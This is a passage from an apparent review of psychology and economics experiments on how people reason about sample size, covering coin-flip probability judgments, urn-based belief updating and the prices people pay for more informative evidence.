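Benjamin and colleagues then repeated the birth study's comparison, with the same eleven categories for each sample size. On average, the customers put the probability of 5 heads in 10 flips at 20% and of 451 to 549 heads in 1,000 flips at 19%. The students' averages were 28% and 34%. The correct probabilities are 25% and 99.8%. The students' distributions for a million flips were also about the same.

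To remove the distortion, Benjamin and colleagues chose five categories that were almost equally probable. If people lean towards an equal split, their answers move closer to the truth with these categories. Any remaining error must come from their beliefs, which must be even further from the truth than their answers.

| Heads in 1,000 flips | Correct | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 487 | 21.5% | 26% |
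| 488 to 496 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 497 to 503 | 18% | 21% |
| 504 to 512 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 513 to 1,000 | 21.5% | 27% |

For 1,000 flips, people put too much probability in the two end categories, 53% in total instead of the correct 43%. They also put slightly too much in the middle category, as if they expected samples to be either almost perfectly balanced or quite far off. Five nearly equal categories for a million flips gave a similar pattern. For 10 flips, the categories were 0 to 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 to 10 heads, and people's mean estimates for the two ends added up to 32% in both experiments, close to the correct 34%. With these categories, people seem to have a reasonable idea of how much samples of 10 vary, but to expect too much variation in samples of 1,000. Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond call this overestimate non-belief in the law of large numbers, and have built a model of it.

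Hardly any participants held the belief that the averages describe. For 1,000 flips, 48% put too much probability in both end categories and 50% put too much in the middle, but only 5% did both. About half the participants may have guessed too wide a spread and the other half too narrow a one, which would not be surprising when the categories are only a few heads wide. When Benjamin and colleagues divided a million flips into three equally likely categories, the mean answers were essentially correct, but only 14% of the students came close to an equal split.

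Wider categories give stronger evidence that people expect too much variation. When the categories were 0 to 450, 451 to 549 and 550 to 1,000 heads, people gave each end category a probability of about 30%, although the correct figure is about 0.1%. Partition dependence is unlikely to produce an error that large. Benjamin and colleagues asked separately about results of 10 flips that have a probability of 0.1%. The pull towards an equal split should be stronger in those questions, but the mean answers were at most 18% among the customers and 4% among the students.

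Another question asked the students for the probabilities of 0 to 909 heads, exactly 910, and 911 or more. On average, they gave 7.5% to exactly 910 and 13.5% to 911 or more. Both are extremely unlikely, but exactly 910 is about nine times as likely as all the higher results together. A tendency to spread probability equally across the categories would shrink the difference between these two without reversing their order, so the students must have believed that 911 or more was likelier than exactly 910.

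The students may have expected large samples to vary so much because they suspected that the coin was biased. Someone who doesn't know how biased a coin is should expect a wide range of possible percentages of heads, however many times it is flipped. But this person should also treat heads as a sign that the coin favours heads. Benjamin and colleagues tested this by telling the students that 1, 2 or 5 randomly chosen flips in a set of 10 were heads, and asking how likely another randomly chosen flip was to be heads. The mean answer fell from 46% to 41% to 37%, when it should have risen. The same happened with larger sets. The students seemed to expect even a few flips to balance out, as the law of small numbers describes, and this expectation is inconsistent with doubts about the coin.

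### Questions that people answer correctly

People do better when a question asks directly about accuracy. In a study by Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, students read about two post offices where young men registered for the draft, 25 a day at one and 100 a day at the other. The national average height was 5 feet 9 inches, and each office recorded the average height of the men who registered each day. One group of students was asked which office had more days with an average of 6 feet or more, and only 8% correctly chose the smaller office. Another group was asked which office's average was closer to the national average on a particular day, and 59% correctly chose the larger office. A third group was asked which office had more days with an average between 5 feet 6 and 6 feet, and 56% correctly chose the larger office.

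The first and third questions are almost equivalent. If the larger office has more days inside the range, the smaller office must have more days outside it, and on about half of those the average will be too tall. Over half the students saw that the larger office would have more days inside the range, but hardly any saw that the smaller office would therefore have more days when the average was too tall.

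The 8% may understate how well people understand sample size. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 3 inches, so the average for 25 men has a standard error of 0.6 inches, and an average of 6 feet is five standard errors above the population mean. Both offices would almost certainly have had no days with an average that high all year, so a student who expected no difference would have been right for practical purposes. But both offices would also have had almost every day inside the range from 5 feet 6 to 6 feet, and 56% of the third group still chose the larger one. The lack of a practical difference between the offices therefore can't explain the gap between the two questions.

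Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer have a different explanation for why people sometimes use sample size and sometimes ignore it. They think most people have a simple intuition that a larger sample gives a more accurate estimate. This is enough when the question concerns a single sample, such as which hospital is more likely to have over 60% boys on one particular day. In their view it is not enough when the question concerns how the results of many samples are spread out, as in the original version with a year of records. In the six results they found for single-sample questions with three options, the median share of correct answers was 76%, compared with 33% for the 29 results about many samples. They also reviewed 35 studies that used other measures, such as people's confidence in an estimate, and found only four in which people largely neglected sample size. (Any clear effect of sample size counted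 in people's favour here, so this leaves open whether they responded to it enough.)

They suggest that people asked about many samples instead answer an easier question about the spread within a single sample. Sedlmeier tested this with the heights of Israeli soldiers. One group of participants drew the distribution of average heights for samples of 20 and 200 soldiers, and another drew the distribution of individual heights. The spread of individual heights should be the same for 20 soldiers as for 200, but the averages should vary less than the individual heights, and much less for 200 soldiers than for 20. Participants drew virtually identical distributions in all four cases. This is similar to an earlier finding by Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, who asked students to recall the post office question. Of the 21 who had got it wrong, 11 remembered it as a question about individual heights and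 only 3 remembered it correctly.

This explanation works well for heights but less well for births and coin flips. A single day's births contain only boys and girls, so a chart of one sample would have two bars, and people who drew a hump across eleven categories can't have been drawing that. The third post office question is also a problem for the theory, because it concerned a year of daily averages and 56% still answered it correctly. Well and colleagues considered the distinction between the two kinds of distribution and decided that it did not explain their results. Whether a question asks about the middle or the extremes seems to matter at least as much as whether it asks about one sample or many.

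People also answer more accurately when the question is about a more extreme result. Maya Bar-Hillel changed the hospital question to 15 and 5 births a day, and asked which hospital had more days on which every baby was a boy. More than half the participants correctly chose the smaller hospital, which would have about 11 such days a year, compared with one in about 90 years at the larger. Only a quarter said "about the same". In a later study she asked different groups about days with more than 60%, 70% or 80% boys, or with boys only, and the share of correct answers rose with the percentage. With boys only, people can work out the answer without knowing about averages, since each extra baby is another chance for a girl. This may be why people who draw the same distribution for every sample size can still get Bar-Hillel's question right.

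### The sample's share of the population

Some people pay attention to sample size but measure it wrongly. Bar-Hillel described two urns, one with 10 beads and one with 100, with the same unknown proportions of red and green. Participants could guess the majority colour after 9 draws from the small urn or after 15 draws from the large one. Each bead went back into the urn before the next draw, so the number of beads in the urn made no difference and the 15 draws were more informative. But 72 of the 110 participants preferred the 9 draws, presumably because 9 is a much larger share of 10 than 15 is of 100.

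The intuition is sound when beads aren't put back after each draw, since 9 draws would then reveal all but one of the beads in the small urn. But population size quickly stops mattering as populations get larger. For a poll of 1,000 people in a town of 100,000, accounting for the town's size reduces the standard error by only half a percent, so a poll of 1,000 is almost as accurate for a whole country as it is for the town.

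Evans and Bradshaw also found that people draw stronger conclusions when the sample is a larger share of the population. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer are less sure that people generally think this way, because the results from two of Bar-Hillel's own problems don't seem to fit. The idea also can't explain people's answers about coin flips, because a set of flips isn't a share of any population.

### What counts as an intuition

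Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982) that "intuitive" has several meanings. A fact can be intuitive because it fits people's picture of the world, or a rule can be intuitive because people apply it. Most people seem to find it intuitive in the first sense that larger samples are more accurate, since more than half choose the larger sample when a question is about accuracy. Far fewer apply the idea when asked how often extreme results occur, and it has almost no effect on the distributions they draw.

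Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, argue that people are more likely to reason statistically when it is clear how the sample arises and what part chance plays. Both are about as clear as they could be with births and coin flips, so people must need something more. The better results for accuracy and for all-boy days suggest that they need a question worded so that part of the reasoning is already done for them. People's estimates of the width of a sampling distribution depend even more on the question. The customers in Pittsburgh gave 451 to 549 heads a mean probability of 19% when there were eleven categories and 40% when there were three, so neither figure can be taken as what they really believed.

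## What people conclude from small and large samples

In an urn experiment, people see a sample and judge which of two containers it came from, which is the reverse of predicting what sample a container will produce.

### The early urn experiments

Benjamin quotes a typical problem that Ward Edwards described in 1968. Two urns hold millions of poker chips. In one urn, 70% of the chips are red and 30% are blue, and in the other the proportions are reversed. Someone picks an urn at random, draws twelve chips from it and gets eight red and four blue. Edwards wrote that most people put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at roughly 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

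Red chips outnumber blue ones by four, and each surplus chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the correct odds are about 30 to 1. An answer of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which would be correct after a single red chip. Two red chips would justify 84%. People who say 70% or 80% are therefore responding to twelve chips as if they had seen only one or two.

Edwards offered the problem only as an illustration, but psychologists ran dozens of similar experiments, most of them published between 1964 and 1973. They often drew real chips in front of the participants. In one experiment, by Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards, 24 students judged every possible sample of 3, 5 and 8 chips from urns with a majority of 60%, 70% or 80%, 57 problems in all. On average the students inferred too little from the samples, and the shortfall was greater for larger samples.

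Benjamin looked for papers that changed the number of draws, kept the rest of the problem fixed, and reported enough to show how the accuracy ratio changed. He found nine, five of them from the 1960s and the latest from 2004. In all nine, the ratio was lower for larger samples. This is good evidence about the direction of the effect, because each comparison took place within one experiment. But the count doesn't measure the size of the effect, because a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 counts the same as a much larger one.

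Economists overlooked most of this work. David Grether brought urn experiments into economics in 1980, but his published article did not mention the psychologists who had already run them. Grether told Benjamin that early drafts had cited them and that, as far as he remembered, a referee had asked him to remove the citations.

### Twelve samples from a spun coin

The best-known measurement of the effect comes from Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They wanted to explain why people are sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. They proposed that people respond mainly to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. If so, people would be too sure when a striking result rests on little data, and not sure enough when a modest result rests on a lot.

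Their first study was the one with the spun coin that favours an unknown side three times out of five. Each student judged twelve samples, all with more heads than tails, and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that the coin favoured heads. The student whose answers came closest to the correct ones won $20. The technical report by Tversky gives the median answer to every problem:

| Heads minus tails | Correct answer | 3 spins | 5 spins | 9 spins | 17 spins | 33 spins |
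|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 54.5% | – |
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 80% | 66.9% | 59.5% | – |
| 5 | 88% | – | 92.5% | 77% | 64.5% | 60% |

Under Bayes' rule, the answers would be the same across each row. The students' answers fall at almost every step, because a surplus of three heads looks much less impressive in seventeen spins than in three.

Some of the problems also have the same or nearly the same proportion of heads but different numbers of spins. Between 2 heads in 3 spins and 6 in 9, the median answer rose from 63% to 66.9%, when it should have risen from 60% to 77%. The students adjusted better for sample size when there were no tails. Their median answer rose from 85% for 3 spins to 92.5% for 5, while the correct answer rises from 77% to 88%. They did worst with 3 heads in 5 spins (60%) and 19 in 33 (58%). The median answer was 60% for both, but the correct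 answer for the second is 88%.

Nine of these twelve medians are within 2.5 percentage points of the percentage of heads in the sample. Six heads in 9 spins is 66.7%, for example, and 11 in 17 is 64.7%. Two of the exceptions are the samples with no tails, where repeating the percentage would have meant claiming certainty. So the typical student may have done little more than report the percentage of heads, as people seem to have done with Kahneman and Tversky's card decks. Benjamin points out that the students' answers changed a little with sample size, which wouldn't have happened if they had only reported the percentage. But the idea has some support elsewhere. Beach, Wise and Barclay proposed it in 1970, and Marks and Clarkson found that about two fifths of their participants seemed to answer this way.

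People also show a preference for proportion when they don't have to give a probability. Evans and Dusoir asked students whether 8 heads and 2 tails are stronger or weaker evidence of a coin biased towards heads than 70 heads and 30 tails. A fair coin gives at least 8 heads in 10 flips about one time in 18, and at least 70 in 100 about one time in 25,000. When one sample had the higher proportion and the other was larger, as in this example, more than two thirds of the students chose the one with the higher proportion. Neither a compressed percentage scale nor a reluctance to sound certain can explain that choice.

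### How strongly the students responded to size

Griffin and Tversky published regression coefficients of 0.81 for strength and 0.31 for weight, which Benjamin recalculated as 1.02 and 0.17.

The earlier draft in Tversky's technical report gives 1.0 and 0.17, almost exactly Benjamin's figures, so the recalculated coefficients are probably right for these medians.

The recalculated figures support the conclusion more strongly than the published ones. In the published figures, people gave proportion nearly three times as much weight as sample size and responded too weakly to both. In the recalculated figures, they gave proportion six times as much weight and their response to it was about right, so they underreacted only to sample size.

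The recalculated equation gives roughly the correct log odds for samples of about five spins, so the students behaved as if nearly every sample had five. They were slightly too sure after three spins, about right after five, and increasingly underconfident with larger samples. But the equation can't hold for a single spin. If that spin lands heads, the equation predicts an answer of more than 80%, while the correct answer is 60%. People who see only one draw don't usually overreact that much, as the pooled results below show.

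### Small samples that all point one way

The study's clearest cases of overreaction are the answers for three heads in three spins and five heads in five. Those answers came from only one small group of students, who imagined the spins and competed for a single prize. Many writers on finance have since used the finding to explain why share prices sometimes overshoot.

Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated the test with real dice and better incentives. They recruited 111 people at the University of Durham. In each round they secretly chose one of two cups of ten-sided dice. Each die in the first cup had six white sides and four blue, and each die in the second had the reverse. They rolled 3, 5, 9 or 17 dice from the chosen cup and announced how many showed each colour.

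The researchers inferred each participant's probabilities from bets instead of asking for them directly. Participants bet with 19 imaginary bookmakers who offered different odds on the two cups, and the researchers paid out on one randomly selected choice. Someone who thinks the blue cup has a 73% chance will bet on white only when white pays enough to make up for its 27% chance, so the odds at which they switch cups reveal the probability they assign to each.

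Caution about risk can distort this measure. A cautious person may bet on the more likely cup even when the other has the higher expected payout, and so seem more certain than they are. Antoniou and colleagues measured each group's caution with a separate set of choices between lotteries with known probabilities, and used it to correct the estimates.

| Dice showing the majority colour | Correct answer | Estimate ignoring caution | Estimate allowing for caution |
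|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 77% | 87.9% | 67.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 92.7% | 70.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 60% | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| 6 of 9 | 77% | 74.5% | 62.0% |
| 11 of 17 | 88% | 79.7% | 63.1% |

Whether people seem to overreact to small one-sided samples depends on the correction. Antoniou and colleagues found even more overreaction to three matching dice than the original study did when they left the correction out, but they found underreaction in every sample when they applied it. The correction assumes that people are as cautious about bets on the dice as about lotteries whose probabilities they know, which is plausible but hard to check.

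People respond weakly to sample size with or without the correction. Going from 2 of 3 dice to 6 of 9 raised the estimate by three or four points in both cases, when it should have risen by 17 points. With the correction, the coefficients were 0.74 for strength and 0.44 for weight.

Antoniou and colleagues conclude that the bias is less than a third as large as the original study suggested. Among samples that justify the same answer, they find an average gap of 6.1 points between people's estimates for the smallest sample and for the larger ones, compared with 20.6 points in Griffin and Tversky's data. That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the correction for caution moves every estimate towards 50% and so shrinks the gaps between them. Without the correction, the average gap was about twice as large. The coefficients are less open to this objection. Strength counted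 1.7 times as much as weight in the dice experiment, compared with 2.6 times in the published figures for the coin and six times in the recalculated ones. So the people who saw real dice and bet real money paid more attention to sample size, but still less than half as much as they should have.

### The pooled experiments

Benjamin combined the results of 16 papers that showed people a whole sample at once and asked which of two mirror-image urns it came from. Fourteen of the papers included problems with equal priors, for a total of 147 such problems. He plotted the participants' log odds against the correct log odds and fitted a straight line. The line's slope, which is the pooled estimate mentioned earlier, was 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid for accuracy.

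It would be easy to read 0.20 as saying that people throw away four fifths of whatever evidence they see. They don't, at least not with small samples:

| Number of draws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy ratio | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.67 |

The figures vary irregularly because they come from different experiments with different urns, but none is close to 0.20. The slope is so low because the problems with the largest correct log odds have the most influence on a fitted line, and these problems have large samples or urns that differ greatly from each other. Across all sample sizes, the accuracy ratio falls as the number of draws rises, most steeply among the smaller samples.

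For a single draw, the mean ratio across 16 problems is 0.70. It is 0.86 across the seven problems in which participants were paid for accuracy. With a 60–40 urn, a ratio of 0.70 means an answer of about 57% when the correct answer is 60%. This is a small underreaction, whereas the coin equation predicts overreaction.

Benjamin then ran Griffin and Tversky's regression on the pooled problems, with a third term for the make-up of the urns.

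| What changes | Bayesian | All experiments | Paid experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample proportion | 1 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sample size | 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| How different the urns are | 1 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

A size coefficient of 0.41 means that ten times as many draws in the same proportion multiply people's log odds by 2.6 instead of the correct 10. People need more than five times as much data to double their log odds. When people are paid, ten times as many draws multiply their log odds by 3.6. These figures are a better guide to the typical size of the effect than the coin study's 0.17, because they cover many more people and problems. But they come from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways. The nine papers that changed only the number of draws avoid this problem.

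People notice only the proportion in the sample. They underreact to the make-up of the urns (bottom row) about as much as they do to the number of draws.

In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, students saw 9 heads in 12 spins of a foreign coin. When the coin was either a type that lands heads 60% of the time or a type that lands heads 25% of the time, their median probability for the 60% type was 80%, while the correct answer is 99.8%. When the alternatives were 60% and 50%, their median was 75%, while the correct answer is 72%. The students inferred far too little from the spins in the first case and slightly too much in the second, because they hardly changed their answer when the alternatives moved closer together. The sample size at which people go from too sure to not sure enough therefore depends on the problem, and there is no reason to expect it to be five elsewhere.

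Many of these samples have exactly the same proportions as one of the urns. In the card-deck study, two thirds of the cards carried an *a* both in the sample and in one of the decks. Grether suspected that an exact match makes people draw an especially strong conclusion, and found some evidence for this in 1980, though much less in his later experiments. If he was right, patterns found by comparing matching samples might not hold for other samples. In the pooled data, the estimated effect of an exact match was close to zero (a coefficient of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.09). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect, but it gives no reason to think that exact matches explain the results.

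### The same draws in one sample or several

Suppose the twelve cards from the earlier example, 8 *a*'s and 4 *b*'s, arrive in two batches, each with 4 *a*'s and 2 *b*'s. A Bayesian would reach the same conclusion as before, because log odds add up and two batches worth 2 units each give the same 4 units as the whole sample.

Dividing a sample into batches can change the conclusion of someone who underreacts to sample size. Suppose a person answers 70% after six cards, and their log odds grow with sample size at the pooled rate of 0.41. If they see all twelve cards at once, they will say about 75%. If they see the cards in two batches and treat each as a fresh sample, the second batch moves them as far as the first did, and they reach 84%. The correct answer is 94%, so dividing the sample removes about half of the error.

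A drawback is that the belief from the first batch becomes the prior for the second, and people give priors too little weight. In experiments where people see draws one at a time, Benjamin puts the average weight on the earlier belief at 0.88, where 1 would be correct. That lowers the final answer in the example only to 83%. Two batches would have less effect than one only if the weight fell below about a third.

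All of this assumes that people treat the batches separately. They might instead remember all the cards and judge them together each time, and then splitting the sample would have no effect. Kraemer and Weber (2004) tested this in *How do people take into account weight, strength and quality* by showing some people a sample of 3 *a*'s and 2 *b*'s, and others the 3 *a*'s and the 2 *b*'s as separate samples. They did the same with 13 *a*'s and 12 *b*'s. The correct answer was 60% every time. The average answers differed between the two presentations, though only marginally for the smaller sample. Shu and Wu, in a 2003 study that Benjamin describes, gave people the same ten signals one, two or five at a time, and the final answers again depended on the grouping.

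So people don't simply pool everything they have seen. It is less clear whether splitting a sample brings them closer to the correct answer. Benjamin also analysed five papers in which people saw the draws one by one and answered after each. The size coefficient was 0.77, nearly twice the 0.41 for samples shown whole. In the two papers whose participants were paid for accuracy, the coefficient was 1.02, and the slope of people's log odds against the correct ones was 0.53. These participants underinferred a good deal, but to about the same degree at every sample size, like the imaginary observer who reports half the correct log odds.

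Two papers that paid participants, with 43 problems, are weak evidence for that conclusion, and they may differ from the whole-sample experiments in other ways. In every sequential experiment that varied the number of draws, people still fell further short of the correct answer after more draws. Two old papers allow a more direct comparison, but they disagree. Sanders found that people gave less extreme answers when they saw the draws in sequence, while Beach, Wise and Barclay found that they gave more extreme ones.

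### What people carry from one draw to the next

Economists usually model people in these sequences as adjusting their last stated probability for each new draw and using no other information. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested this model. Participants saw four balls, one at a time, and gave a probability after each. In a separate task, Sarnoff gave the same people a prior probability and showed them one ball. Sarnoff could therefore match nearly every step in a sequence to a case in which the same person started from the same probability and saw the same colour.

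The two answers differed, which they wouldn't have if only the last probability mattered. Beliefs that people had built up themselves became more extreme by as much as 15 percentage points, about what one extra ball would justify. People seem to have kept the earlier balls in mind and judged the sequence at least partly as a whole.

In Sarnoff's study, two balls of one colour and one of the other justified the same answer as a single ball of the first colour. Yet people gave answers 4 to 10 points higher when they had seen more balls, even after Sarnoff allowed for the different probabilities they had started from. In the coin study, by contrast, the same surplus persuaded people less in a larger sample. The students in that study saw only the totals and could compare proportions at a glance, whereas Sarnoff's participants watched the evidence build up. Sarnoff's sequences of four balls are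 too short to show whether the effect would last through thirty.

A quarter to a third of Sarnoff's participants also reacted too strongly when the latest ball contradicted the earlier ones. After three balls of one colour and one of the other, this group's answers were 25 to 57 points lower when the odd ball came last than when it came earlier. For them, the order of four draws could matter more than the number of draws. Order had almost no effect on the majority's answers.

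Most people don't want to rely on the probability they last stated. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) recruited 860 people online and showed them samples of 1 to 15 balls from one of two bags, with 6 red balls and 4 blue in one and the reverse in the other. Participants who expected a new ball later chose whether to see their own earlier probability or the original draws when it arrived, and 68% chose the draws. In another group, who knew that no new ball was coming, 60% still wanted to look at the draws again instead of relying on their earlier answer.

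The number of balls made no difference to this preference. Some participants answered separately for samples of 2 to 5 balls and samples of 12 to 15, and they were about as keen to see the draws again for either size. Their preference depended instead on how confident they had been in their answer. People also didn't seem to know which format suited them, since those who chose to see the draws again were not the ones whose accuracy improved when they did. Of the people who preferred the draws to their own probability, 76% would rather have had the correct probability from a computer, so they did not object to summaries in general.

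People can also misjudge the combined evidence when each piece is summarized as a conclusion. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, find that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a positive result on either of two independent tests raises the probability to 10%. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 11, so two of them raise the probability to 55%. Someone who averages the conclusions stays at 10%, however many tests come back positive.

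## How people value more informative evidence

People who learn too little from large samples should also be unwilling to pay much for them, as Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond's model of non-belief in the law of large numbers predicts. Economists test this by asking people how much they would pay for a piece of evidence before they see it. These prices are a useful check on the urn experiments because they come from a decision with consequences rather than an answer on a percentage scale.

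### What a signal is worth

Evidence is worth money if it can change a decision for the better. Suppose someone wins £10 for guessing which of two equally likely urns is on the table. Without evidence they will be right half the time, so the game is worth £5 on average. A signal that names the correct urn 75% of the time raises this to £7.50, so the signal itself is worth £2.50. In general,

value = prize × (accuracy − 1/2)

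Each extra percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth 10p, whether it takes the signal from 60% to 61% or from 98% to 99%.

People who misjudge how much they will learn from a signal will offer the wrong price for it. An example is a person who always reports half the correct log odds and prices a signal by how confident they expect to be after seeing it.

| Accuracy of the signal | This person's confidence after seeing it | Correct price | This person's price |
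|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | £1.00 | £0.51 |
| 75% | 63% | £2.50 | £1.34 |
| 90% | 75% | £4.00 | £2.50 |
| 99% | 91% | £4.90 | £4.09 |
| 100% | 100% | £5.00 | £5.00 |

Suppose someone wins £10 if they correctly guess which of two equally likely outcomes occurred, and they can buy a signal before guessing. If they treat the signal as having half its actual log odds, they will pay £2.50 for one that is right 90% of the time, although it is worth £4 on average. They will pay the full £5 for a perfect signal, because half of infinite log odds is still infinite. Raising the signal's accuracy from 99% to 100% adds 91p to the price they will pay, but only 10p to what the signal is worth.

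Some imperfect signals can also bring certainty. Suppose a signal is always red with urn A, but with urn B it is red 40% of the time and blue 60% of the time. Blue proves that the urn is B, while red leaves some doubt. Guessing A after red and B after blue is right 80% of the time, so this signal is worth £3, the same as an ordinary signal with 80% accuracy. The person who halves log odds would pay £2.29 for the signal that can bring certainty and only £1.67 for the ordinary one. A single error in updating can therefore make people both underprice accurate signals and prefer signals that might bring certainty.

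### Underpriced accuracy and a taste for certainty

Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, ran a laboratory experiment on how people value noisy information. Participants responded too little when a signal became more informative, and so undervalued high-quality information. They also disproportionately preferred information that might yield certainty.

Ambuehl and Li also measured how much participants changed their beliefs when they saw the signals, and concluded that both biases came mainly from how people update. Participants inferred too little from a signal when its probabilities under the two hypotheses were far apart, and too much when the probabilities were close together. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found the same pattern in an experiment and in data from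 betting and financial markets. Halving the log odds therefore describes people's response to strong signals better than their response to weak ones.

Some participants consistently changed their beliefs a lot when they saw a signal, while others hardly changed them. Ambuehl and Li found that a person's responsiveness helped explain their behaviour in two different kinds of choice, which would not happen if the differences were purely random errors. Responsiveness was unrelated to proxies for mathematical aptitude, which suggests that trouble with the arithmetic is not the main cause, although a rough proxy could miss a weak relationship. Because a group can include some people who are close to Bayesian and others who barely react, an average price may describe few of them.

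### From accuracy to sample size

Ambuehl and Li varied the accuracy of a single signal, not the number of observations. The two are related, because a sample is itself a signal whose accuracy is the chance that its majority colour matches the urn's. For urns split 60–40 and a £10 prize, the values are:

| Balls drawn | Chance that the majority is right | Value of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | £1.00 |
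| 5 | 68% | £1.80 |
| 25 | 85% | £3.50 |
| 101 | 98% | £4.80 |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | £5.00 |

The value of a larger sample levels off, so a person who refuses to pay more than 20p to go from 101 balls to 1,001 is not making a mistake. If people underreact to sample size, the middle of the table should show too small a difference between the prices of 5 balls and 101.

In the pooled urn experiments, people responded to the make-up of the urns about as weakly as to the number of draws. If people underprice a signal because they underrate its accuracy, they will probably underprice a large sample too. They may underprice samples even more, because they have to work out the accuracy for themselves, and most people expect large samples to vary more than they do. The preference for certainty won't make them value large samples more, since no number of draws from these urns can completely rule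 one of them out.

To value a sample, people must also value several pieces of evidence together, which they find hard. Guan (2024), in *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*, asked participants to guess the shape of an object that a computer drew from ten triangles and ten circles. Each source of information revealed which group of objects contained the drawn one. Participants who chose between two pairs of sources picked the more valuable pair only 56% of the time. When Guan merged each pair into a single source with the same content, they chose correctly 77% of the time.

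These participants used the evidence well enough once they had it, as 85% of their guesses with pairs of sources were the best possible. But they had trouble judging the pairs beforehand. The two pairs always shared one source, and people tended to ignore it and compare the remaining sources on their own, even though a source's value depends on what it adds to the other source in its pair. Draws from an urn are simpler to compare, because more draws are never worse than fewer. However, someone who has seen part of a sample and is deciding what the rest is worth faces the same problem.

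The direct test would be to ask people to price samples of several sizes. Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, proposes such an experiment, with five sample sizes. The samples come from a bag of 100 balls in which every number of blue balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and participants win €15 for correctly guessing the colour of a further ball and €5 otherwise. A Bayesian who cares only about the average payout would pay about €1.67 for one draw, €2.38 for 20 and never more than €2.50. Most bags are lopsided enough that one draw provides most of the useful information, so a person who ignored sample size would make only a small error. Bags split 60–40 would give a much clearer result.

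### Paying for one or three more balls

Çelen, Geng and Li (2020), in *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, asked people to price a few extra draws. In their experiment, 100 students at Xiamen University saw one ball drawn from one of two urns and guessed which urn it came from. They then stated the most they would pay, out of 300 tokens, to see one or three more balls before guessing again. A correct final guess earned another 300 tokens.

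A computer drew a random price, and students whose limit was at least that high bought the balls at that price. A student's limit affected whether they bought but not what they paid, so their best strategy was to state their true value. This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists often use to measure willingness to pay.

One more ball is worth nothing in this game. If it matches the first, the student keeps the same guess. If it differs, the two balls cancel out and both guesses are equally good. Three more balls have a small value, because all three may differ from the first and justify a switch. With urns split 60–40, switching in that case raises the overall chance of winning by 4.8 percentage points, which is worth about 14 tokens.

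| Price in tokens | 60–40 urns | 75–25 urns | 90–10 urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more ball: correct price | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One more ball: average, no feedback | 49 | 51 | 66 |
| One more ball: average, with feedback | 54 | 37 | 28 |
| Three more balls: correct price | 14 | 28 | 22 |
| Three more balls: average, no feedback | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| Three more balls: average, with feedback | 83 | 66 | 35 |
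| Knowing the urn for certain: correct price | 120 | 75 | 30 |

The students offered far too much for the evidence. With 90–10 urns, those who never learned which urn had been used offered 98 tokens to see three balls, more than three times the value of knowing the urn for certain. Those who learned the answer after each round offered 35 tokens.

Participants also paid too much for extra data. Without feedback, going from one ball to three raised the average price by 45, 46 and 32 tokens for the three kinds of urn, when it should have risen by 14, 28 and 22. Underreaction to sample size would lead people to pay too little for the extra balls, so this result rules out the claim that they always do. But three balls are a very small sample, and the result doesn't show whether people would pay enough for a hundred.

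Cancelling the free ball, as Guan's participants cancelled the shared source, could explain at most part of why the students offered so much for extra balls. Someone who ignored the free ball completely but judged the rest correctly would pay 30 tokens for one ball from 60–40 urns and 44 for three, while the students offered 49 and 94 without feedback.

Çelen and colleagues suggest that people make random errors when they form their beliefs, so another ball is useful as a check. The students' first guesses give this some support. Without feedback, 13% of guesses went against the colour of the ball when the urns were split 60–40, but only 3% did when they were split 90–10.

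### Choosing between options with small and large samples

People often choose between options they know different amounts about, rather than buying data. A firm may have to choose between an experienced applicant with a long record and a new graduate with almost none. Kutzner, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Choosing the Devil You Don’t Know*, point out that the shorter record can be an advantage. If the firm needs someone exceptional, and the long record shows only good performance, the graduate may be the better bet because the firm knows too little about them to rule out that they are exceptional.

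Kutzner and colleagues asked 73 students at the University of Warwick to choose between two wheels of fortune, each with a blue and a red segment. They told the students that every possible split between the colours was equally likely, and showed them the results of a few spins of one wheel and many spins of the other. Students won 25 pence if their chosen wheel landed on blue at least 50 times in the next 100 spins.

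When both samples had the same proportion of blue, many students used sample size correctly:

| Small sample | Large sample | Chance of winning with the small-sample wheel | Chance of winning with the large-sample wheel | Students choosing the small-sample wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 blue | 9 of 36 blue | 10% | about 0% | 63% |
| 4 of 8 blue | 18 of 36 blue | 49% | 48% | 27% |
| 6 of 8 blue | 27 of 36 blue | 90% | about 100% | 23% |

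Most students took the better-known wheel when the chances were practically equal, so a larger sample had some appeal of its own. But a majority still chose the small sample when only that sample gave them a real chance.

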